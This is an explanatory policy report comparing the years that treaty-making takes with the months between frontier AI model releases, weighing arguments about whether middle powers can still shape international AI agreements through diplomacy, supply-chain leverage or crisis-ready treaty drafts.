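# Treaty-making timescales and frontier AI release cycles: can middle-power diplomacy keep up?

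## The two timescales: how treaties are made and how fast AI models change

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. States have used treaties to limit nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, and since 2023 governments, researchers and AI companies have discussed whether something similar could govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the vocabulary in that discussion comes from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It notes that many policy proposals copy nuclear institutions, for example by calling for an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. According to Hatz, critics of the analogy point to several differences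 between the two technologies, including that AI develops quickly and unpredictably.

The difference in speed between treaty-making and AI development matters most to countries that build no frontier models. Nuclear treaties took years or decades to make, and smaller states gained influence over them by patiently building coalitions. Leading AI models now replace one another within weeks or months.

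### From proposal to working verification

A treaty usually begins when one government or a small group proposes it to others in a speech, a working paper or a United Nations resolution. Nobody has to respond, and this stage can last indefinitely. Formal talks need a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by the participating states on who will negotiate, where, about what and under which voting procedure. States that dislike the likely outcome often fight hardest at this stage, because they can obstruct with few consequences. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, agreed in 1995 on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Thirty years later, its members had still not held sustained talks on one. The Conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

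Once formal talks open, delegations exchange drafts, bracket disputed words and wait for instructions from their capitals. Negotiating time runs from the start of these talks to an agreed or signed text. Negotiators fix the wording at adoption, after which a government can accept the text or stay out but cannot edit it. States then sign the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, though the detailed obligations do not yet apply to it.

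Ratification is the state's formal consent to those obligations, and it often needs a vote in the legislature. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty then enters into force, or becomes binding, usually after a set number of ratifications. Some treaties also require particular states to ratify, which is why the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), open for signature since 1996, is still not in force. Verification takes more time after that, because somebody has to hire inspectors, build instruments and conclude detailed access agreements with each country.

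Histories seldom count every stage of making a treaty. The usual dates for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1965 to 1968, cover only the negotiations. Ireland had raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, the treaty entered into force in March 1970, and the IAEA settled its standard inspection agreement after that. The treaty took three years if one counts only the negotiations, but twelve from first proposal to entry into force, so the choice of dates can make treaties look quick or hopelessly slow. For comparison with AI, the most relevant date is probably when obligations begin to change behaviour, which is also the hardest to pin down.

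### Middle powers and their methods

A middle power is a state that cannot set the course of a technology alone but can shape the rules for it by acting with others. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway are typical examples. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington policy institute Brookings, applies the term to Europe, Japan and South Korea among others, and concludes that none of them can match the United States or China across the whole chain from minerals and chips to finished models. The sums involved support this conclusion. According to Brookings, five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for very large AI computing centres, backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money.

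The dependence has already had practical effects. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. The American industry also depends on European, Japanese and South Korean firms for lithography systems, high-bandwidth memory and production equipment. Brookings advises against using those positions as leverage.

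In treaty-making, middle powers have mostly relied on diplomatic work. They form blocs of like-minded states that speak and vote together, so that a great power has to answer the group rather than each country separately. They draft text early, because the first workable draft tends to set what everyone else argues about. They host talks, as Canada did with the landmine ban signed in Ottawa in 1997, which gives them some control over the schedule and the guest list. They also offer technical expertise. Swedish and Norwegian seismologists earned their countries a hearing on the test ban by showing how to detect underground explosions.

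All four methods are slow, and the last one especially depends on the technology staying fairly stable while experts from different countries agree on what it can do. They also work mainly in the early stages of a treaty. After signature, a middle power can ratify promptly and lobby others to follow, but it cannot decide whether the US Senate approves the treaty or when China ratifies it.

### How fast the leading model changes

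A release cycle is the time between one leading AI model and the next one to surpass it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the technology, compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

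The seven-week figure makes the pace of change sound more dramatic than it is. Many of the gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, a score of 150.5 with a range of 147.4 to 157.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, has 153.4 with a range of 150.9 to 160.4. Gemini 3 Pro was probably better, but the ranges mostly overlap. Some of the changes also replaced one model with another from the same company. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies from March 2023 to November 2026. Since Claude 3 Opus took the lead, there has been about one every three months.

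The top score is a steadier measure than which model holds it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The top score in November 2026 may be above that line. On Globaia's chart it reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November; the best model of April had scored about 161. Part of the gap could arise because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models, which can shift older scores by a few points. Fable 5.2 also took first place from a Google model on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

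The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised the measure. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run unattended. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

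*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and raised the possibility that the trend had sped up from 2024. Later estimates suggest that it did. Using METR's data from 2023 onward, Globaia puts the doubling time at 129 days, a little over four months.

These later figures are quite uncertain. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used through the summer of 2026, and by April the leading model had reached about 17. The suite had few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. The human times are also noisy. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%,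 and could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If the error were the same for every model, it would matter little here, since a 30% cut equals about two months of progress at a four-month doubling. However, METR expects the bias to be worst for the most capable models, which would make recent growth look faster than it was.

METR updated its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in the second half of its full title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can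 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models now finish tasks of about one working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is third-hand and deserves less weight than METR's own.

AI models look weaker on evidence from real workplaces. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours, far shorter than a working week, rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate both the current ability of AI systems and its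 growth. He is persuasive about current ability, but the case on growth is less settled, since the success rate OpenAI reports doubled in seven months.

There is also some evidence that the pace is rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an inspection inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

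### Three years of talks, in doublings

If negotiations took three years, as they did for the NPT, and the time horizon doubled every four months, it would double nine times during the talks, a 512-fold increase. If the best model could do a one-hour task when the talks opened, the best model at signing could do a task of 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. With a new leading model every seven weeks, the lead would change about 22 times over the same three years. The NPT then took another 20 months to enter into force, which would add five more doublings and about 12 more changes of leader.

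The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the same three years show at each published rate.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Doublings in three years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, trend since 2019 | 5.1 | about 35-fold |
| 129 days | Globaia, from METR data since 2023 | 8.5 | about 360-fold |
| 4 months | rounded recent rate | 9 | 512-fold |
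| 3.6 months | Faisal, relaying The Information | 10 | 1,024-fold |

The change looks smaller on Epoch's index than the 512-fold figure suggests. At 14 points a year, the index would rise 42 points in three years. That is still a large change, about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Globaia's chart.

This arithmetic conveys scale but doesn't predict how a treaty would fare, and it assumes that a trend few people trust beyond a year will hold for three. More importantly, a treaty regulates the conduct of states, and through them companies, rather than benchmark scores. It might require them to report large training runs or admit inspectors to data centres. The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons did not lapse when warhead designs improved, and a duty to admit inspectors could likewise outlast 22 leading models. A duty that begins at a capability threshold, meaning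 a stated level of AI ability or computing power, is more likely to become outdated, because the threshold may be in the wrong place by the time the treaty takes effect.

Views differ on whether middle powers can still shape the rules for frontier AI through diplomacy that takes years, when the technology changes within months. One view is that they cannot, because any treaty they help to write will arrive after the decisions that matter. A second is that treaties can be quick once governments are alarmed, after what the researcher Oliver Guest calls a risk awareness moment, when concern about extreme AI risk makes drastic measures politically possible. A third is that faster, revisable agreements should replace treaties, using soft law (agreed commitments without legal force) or adjustment clauses, which let parties change technical terms without a new ratification. A fourth is that governments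 and companies should slow AI development itself, so that diplomacy has time to work.

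## The view that treaties will come too late for middle powers

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the fullest case that treaties will arrive after the decisions that matter. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025) opens with the victors of the First World War, who continued a costly naval arms race for four years after it ended. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht concludes that states make such agreements when their political incentives change, however good the earlier proposals were. He thinks it is nearly impossible to agree on meaningful international rules before powerful AI arrives, and he wants researchers to prepare for narrow deals made in reaction to a crisis.

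### Talks that outlast the models

The leading model would change many times during a three-year negotiation, but Leicht worries more that governments will change their minds. He expects many of them to "wake up" to AI several times, and each time to revise their views on which risks are real and which benefits they must not miss. A compromise reached before one of these shifts may be of little use after it. Talks that began with deepfakes, copyright or jobs would have to start again if the focus moved to weapons and strategic rivalry. Governments also cannot pick the right delegates in advance, because nobody knows which problem will become urgent first.

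Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical regulation of a consumer market. Once AI became a mainstream political subject, ministers and heads of government took over from ministry advisers and reopened compromises they had not made. Leicht notes that the act almost failed. It passed under European procedures that let a majority outvote objectors. A treaty conference that works by consensus has no such procedure, so the example is stronger evidence about treaties than about slow rule-making in general.

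### Great powers with little reason to sign

Leicht argues that Washington needs almost nothing from other countries on AI governance. American politicians could make most changes to how companies build or release AI through state or federal law. The things they want from allies, such as manufacturing, military bases and help with export controls, have little to do with regulating AI. A process led by China without equal American backing would also fail, because countries that joined it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Enforceable rules would also require outsiders to inspect models and training methods, which both great powers increasingly treat as strategic secrets.

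McBride and Thierer (2025) make an American version of the objection in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. They argue that a treaty would bind the United States while its rivals cheated, caught up and perhaps overtook it. They add that nuclear treaties had a clear goal and covered scarce, bulky materials that inspectors could monitor, whereas countries cannot agree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means. This argument works best against broad treaties about values. A duty to report large training runs would not require agreement on what is fair, but checking the reports would still require some access, which McBride and Thierer think states and companies are very unlikely to grant. They also thought AI was unlikely to create new weapons threats, but seventeen months later the US government restricted two American models on national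 security grounds. Their claim that Washington has no interest in limits now looks weaker than their claim that it will not accept limits written by others.

### A weakening hand

Middle powers may also lose bargaining power the longer they wait. In 2025 Leicht already thought that their governments knew less about AI than the governments they hoped to constrain. He points to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, yet neither India nor the EU fought hard for better treatment. Leicht takes this as evidence that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

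Leicht (2026) argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that rules that reach foreign companies through a country's own market also lose force with repetition, working best the first time, while the subject is obscure and mid-level officials handle it. AI is no longer obscure, and Washington now watches closely for foreign rules that affect its technology companies.

The Financial Times columnist Gideon Rachman raised related doubts in November 2026, in a column that the Straits Times ran as *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) and the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*. He was responding to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's call at Davos for middle powers to act together. Rachman grants that they have achieved some things, including European financing for Ukraine and a fighter jet that Britain, Japan and Italy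 are developing together. But he expects their dependence on American and Chinese technology to grow as AI becomes central to the economy. Mistral, often described as Europe's leading AI company, was valued at about $24 billion, while Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public that month.

Rachman also sees a problem with who would represent the middle powers. The Europeans who wanted a seat in talks on Ukraine proposed a team of five countries, the European Commission, the European Council and possibly NATO. Japan and South Korea have long had tense relations, and India would reject the label of middle power. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia had just met in Shenzhen without any of them. Rachman is not writing specifically about AI treaties, but a bloc that cannot decide who speaks for it will probably take longer to agree on a text, and a great power will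 probably find that text easier to ignore.

### What the effort costs

Leicht's 2026 essay is a plea to AI safety advocates, many of whom hope to use middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that this work uses up talent and money that could go elsewhere, but he is more concerned that it damages advocates' credibility. In his view, when advocates ask a country to use its limited leverage over Washington for the good of the whole world, their own government stops listening to them on everything else, and opponents in the United States can dismiss safety proposals as European imports.

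Leicht would rather see that effort go into three problems at home. Criminals and terrorists using AI may hit rich countries with unprepared governments first, so those countries need defences. If AI companies displace workers, a great power can tax them and redistribute the money, but a middle power can do little when the revenue moves abroad. Countries that feel threatened might also start wars or use their control of chip supplies to try to halt AI development, which would make the AI transition more dangerous. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can hope to win is the one to adopt frontier AI well in their governments and economies. Leicht thinks middle powers could regain global influence, but only if they first grow strong by pursuing their own interests.

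Leicht offers no figures for the size of this trade-off, and it applies much better to small advocacy groups than to foreign ministries, which employ diplomats anyway. Oladimeji, answering Leicht in an online forum, disputes that the two kinds of work compete, arguing that a Nigerian policymaker who understands how AI fails can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. That seems right for expertise but is less convincing for political capital, since a government that confronts Washington over frontier models has less goodwill left for its next request.

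### Eighteen days in June 2026

The export-control directive of June 2026 covered Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for public use. Leicht had anticipated something similar in the subtitle of a May essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, which predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

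Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company objected that the flaws this method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source of the report that prompted the ban.

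Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. The episode lasted 18 days, less than half the time that a leading model typically holds first place. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing future models and to report malicious activity. These are roughly the duties that a treaty might place on AI companies, but Anthropic owed them to one government. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports from the letter that the Commerce Department also kept the right to reconsider if circumstances changed.

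National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) concludes that legal authority over a company extends to its models everywhere, and adds that Beijing holds equivalent power over Chinese laboratories. Allies do not seem to have figured in the decision. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht describes them as "collateral damage" of a domestic worry about cybersecurity, for which export controls were simply the strongest tool available.

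The comparison with treaties is a little unfair, since any government can quickly give orders to its own companies. The quick decision was also not a good one, if Anthropic's account is right. But middle powers lost access and regained it over those 18 days without negotiating or having a say in either decision.

### Four worlds and one recommendation

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats the June cutoff as a warning and asks what governments should do when they cannot know how AI will develop. The answer depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of open-source models and other inexpensive substitutes. Combining these two variables gives four scenarios.

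Chokepoint World results from fast progress and a large gap between the best models and cheap ones. A few companies have systems that are hard to copy, because the systems need enormous computing power and the companies have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The US government then has the motive and the means to ration access. Judging by their names, the other scenarios fit the remaining combinations fairly well. Tiered Access makes most sense where progress is slower but the best models are still well ahead. Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage fit worlds where cheap models nearly match the best ones, so countries compete on how well they use them. Transform or Die suits fast progress, which makes that competition urgent, and Adopt for Advantage suits slower progress, which gives countries more time.

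Winter-Levy and his colleagues favour supply-chain leverage because it is useful in almost all of these futures, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. A country that makes something the American AI industry cannot do without gives Washington a reason not to cut it off. They concede that the two variables affect each other and that the world may move between scenarios, but they warn against waiting for certainty, and cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded. Their list of strategies already under discussion ranges from sovereign models to faster adoption and does not include a treaty.

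### Slowness or refusal?

On Leicht's account, and on McBride and Thierer's, the United States would decline to sign a frontier AI treaty even if one could be ready in three months. This argument therefore seems to depend more on US refusal than on the slowness of treaty-making.

Recent bloc-building also shows that dozens of governments can join an initiative within a year if a great power wants them to. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026) counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 members and soon had 37. However, Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and neither bloc was set up to limit its sponsor's own models, so their growth is weak evidence of how long binding limits would take.

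Slow treaty-making would matter more if Washington or Beijing became willing to make an agreement. That willingness might last a few months, until an election or a new model changed the government's priorities, and a three-year process could easily miss it.

### Is leverage any quicker?

Leverage may also take too long to build. Taiwan began specialising in chips more than forty years ago. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) also suggests specialising in one part of the supply chain, but as advice for the intermediate to long term. The supply of minerals changes just as slowly. China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard. The members of Pax Silica cannot replace that capacity quickly.

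Leicht and the podcast host Danny Buerkli discussed a window for action of perhaps a few years. If that is right, Leicht's objection that treaties will come too late also applies to a country that starts building a chokepoint now. The strategy mainly helps countries that already have a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands with ASML's lithography machines or South Korea with memory chips, and most middle powers have none.

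Even they were cut off in June. Leicht acknowledges in *The Moonshot* that economic interdependence may not restrain an administration that acts on impulse, but still sees leverage and access deals as the best chance for allies. The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the strategy itself, arguing in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen Europe's dependence on them.

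### Those who still want agreements

Forethought, a research group, has published a plan for middle powers to use leverage to bind the great powers. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI advances. They would then use it to ensure that any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. A country with leverage still has to decide what to ask for, and it needs some kind of agreement to hold the other side to what it promises.

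Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, responds to the problem of refusal. He accepts that a full treaty may be too ambitious while the United States and China disagree about the gravest risks, and that terms fixed today could become obsolete. But he thinks doing nothing would be worse, since a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it is American or Chinese. He argues for talks between the two governments, which gives middle powers no obvious role.

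Others reply that middle powers are weak mainly when they act alone. Brookings argues that they can preserve real technological choice by acting together, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes small alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that pool computing power and research and threaten to switch to open models if Washington restricts access. Under the Carnegie variables, this threat is credible if free models are nearly as good as the best, because the alliance would lose little by switching. In Chokepoint World, switching would hurt the alliance far more than it hurt Washington.

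Leicht still sees a role for diplomats, provided they prepare for a crisis. He imagines leaders at a summit at two in the morning, after a cyberattack or an engineered disease, who need short proposals that they can adopt in parts. He wants researchers to have these ready "in the drawer", and countries with a tradition of mediation, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn enough about AI to be useful when a crisis comes. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of the United States, China and Russia, though the United States left it in 2018.

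## The view that treaties can be quick once governments are alarmed

Leicht expects a crisis to produce narrow deals at most, but other researchers expect more. They think the length of talks depends more on political will than on the difficulty of the subject, and that alarmed governments could settle in a few years what they would otherwise discuss for decades. If drafts, coalitions and tested verification methods already exist when governments become alarmed, diplomats can spend their time on the questions that only governments can decide.

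Oliver Guest, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, tried in 2023 to estimate how quick alarmed governments would be.

### Guest's forecast

Guest studied a possible agreement between the United States and China to regulate the large training runs used to build AI models. He thought it was out of reach until a risk awareness moment, which he defined separately for each audience. Officials, voters and company staff can become alarmed at different times, and their concern may build gradually rather than follow a single accident. Drastic measures then become possible, though governments might still fail to agree on them or decide that AI's benefits justify the danger. Guest thought one alarmed great power might be enough, since it could offer the other concessions on unrelated matters.

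He estimated how long the talks would take by averaging the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements, giving most weight to those he found most relevant.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear arms, such as SALT I and New START | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
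| Agreements on nuclear inspections ("safeguards") between the IAEA and richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 |

Guest then adjusted the average of about 4.5 years. He expected fear of catastrophe to speed up the talks, although governments might also stall while they learned which safety measures worked. He also started the clock at the risk awareness moment instead of the first formal session, and thought this earlier start would add only months. He forecast four years from that moment to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

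The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for 41% of the average. If they are left out and the other weights are scaled up, the average falls to 3.3 years. Guest's other choices hardly matter, since weighting all five groups equally would give 4.6 years. The safeguards figure also measures something different, the time between a country joining the NPT and its inspection agreement entering into force. It therefore includes ratification and any years in which a government saw no reason to hurry. The NPT allowed at most two years for this step.

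That is a good reason to leave the safeguards agreements out when estimating negotiating time. But they are the best evidence in Guest's data on how long inspections take to arrange after a treaty exists, and he was optimistic on that point. He thought it about 70% likely that states would have the AI agreement in force, or would mostly be observing it informally, within six months of signature. Fear might well make governments comply early, but the safeguards record suggests that inspectors would still come much later.

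The two multilateral groups carry half of the weight, but one is a subset of the other, so some treaties are counted twice. Guest acknowledged that overlaps like this make the spread look narrower than it is. A more serious problem is that all five groups contain only agreements that states completed, so the average leaves out cases like the thirty years without a fissile material treaty in Geneva. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements fail and found none, so he used his own judgment. If the United States and China were both alarmed and advocates pushed hard, he gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on terms among themselves, and then a 70% chance of serious talks with China. Together these give about a 40% chance of serious talks, and the four-year forecast applies only to those cases.

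Four years is also slow compared with AI progress. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the time horizon of the best model would double 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase. Even in two years, the low end of Guest's interval, it would double six times, a 64-fold increase. The view therefore depends most on governments restraining AI companies while they negotiate. Guest thought they might do so to show good faith, but his reference classes provide no evidence for this.

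Guest left open whether four years would be soon enough. Another researcher, who adopted his figure, put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more. That estimate relied on a 2023 review in which the median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2045, and many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

### Three drafts

In 2023 Guest advised the field of AI governance, then about 100 people, to have roughly eight of them study strategy and write proposals for international agreements. Another 20 or 30 people would push for a deal, but only if an exceptional opportunity arose, such as serious interest from world leaders. Several groups have since written proposals, which differ a good deal in how much they would leave to diplomats.

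The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. According to MIRI's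 *Summary*, the draft's fifteen articles include procedures for disputes, amendment and withdrawal, and allow narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence if other methods fail.

MIRI left the annexes for later and calls its numbers guesses. Diplomats would still have to define an AI chip precisely and decide how inspectors should monitor permitted training. Scher and colleagues suggest that such details might stay outside the agreement, as they did under the NPT, where the IAEA agreed on inspection terms with each country separately. Those safeguards agreements took richer countries 9.4 years on average, so MIRI has postponed the part of nuclear treaty-making that took longest in Guest's data.

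MIRI has also changed its proposal for who should govern. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had an executive council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. In the November 2025 draft, the council starts with only the United States and China and may later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. Canada or Norway could have stood for election to the earlier council but would have to be invited to join the newer one.

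Treaty drafts also become outdated while they wait to be signed. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, a computing limit that MIRI drafted in 2025 and governments signed in 2029 would permit models as capable as those that would have needed about 80 times as much computing in 2025. This is partly why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research and lets parties change the thresholds.

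*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. Government AI safety institutes would test models above a computing threshold during training, and if an institute judged a model too dangerous, the state responsible would have to pause its development. Private auditors could check companies' security and risk management. The treaty text names no threshold. The proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would leave the choice to the institutes.

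The harder question in this draft is what counts as an unacceptable risk. The British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Because of secrecy, each institute would probably also have to test the companies in its own country, and other governments would have to accept the results. Washington seems unlikely to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model without a long negotiation over methods.

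How an agreement should end has received less attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none that defined when it would have achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO, which leaves out Japan and South Korea, though he expects signatories to press other states to join.

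Finke's solution gets a treaty signed by leaving the most contentious question to be settled over the next five years. That may be sensible, since governments would learn a lot in that time. But a government that fears a permanent ban would want to know the conditions for lifting it before signing, and Finke reports that some people see the lack of consensus on how a ban would end as a barrier to agreement.

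### Verification before the treaty

Preparation can also include setting up a way to check compliance. MIRI points out that the IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT, so negotiators could hand the inspections to an existing body. AI has no equivalent body. The earlier MIRI draft would give states 120 days after entry into force to find and register every large cluster of chips, supervised by an agency that the same treaty creates. This schedule looks unrealistic unless somebody has already done much of the work.

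Of the preparatory steps he considered, Guest was most enthusiastic about ways to monitor the use of computing power, because he thought an agreement on training would be unenforceable without them. Scholefield and colleagues rank four broad approaches from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing of data centres, inspections, and devices built into the chips. The devices need more research, and owners might have to replace or refit chips already in use.

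Middle powers could start on the easier methods without waiting for Washington or Beijing. They could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as Scholefield and colleagues recommend, and record sales of advanced chips. Several also have institutes that test models. None of this depends on a risk awareness moment, and a government could justify most of it on ordinary security grounds.

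### A coalition that starts without the great powers

A more ambitious proposal would have middle powers organise the agreement themselves, by forming a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Its designers argue that without such a coalition, a country unable to compete in AI has only the "Vassal's Wager" of siding with a superpower and hoping that it wins, keeps its AI under control and respects its allies afterwards. They suggest MIRI's articles on verification as a possible model for the monitoring.

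Any state could join, and the agreement would take effect once its members held at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to import outsiders' AI services. If a country outside the coalition crossed agreed lines in AI research, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. They would act together so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that the last one outside would have little choice but to follow.

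The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet it, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. According to Rachman, India would reject even the label of middle power.

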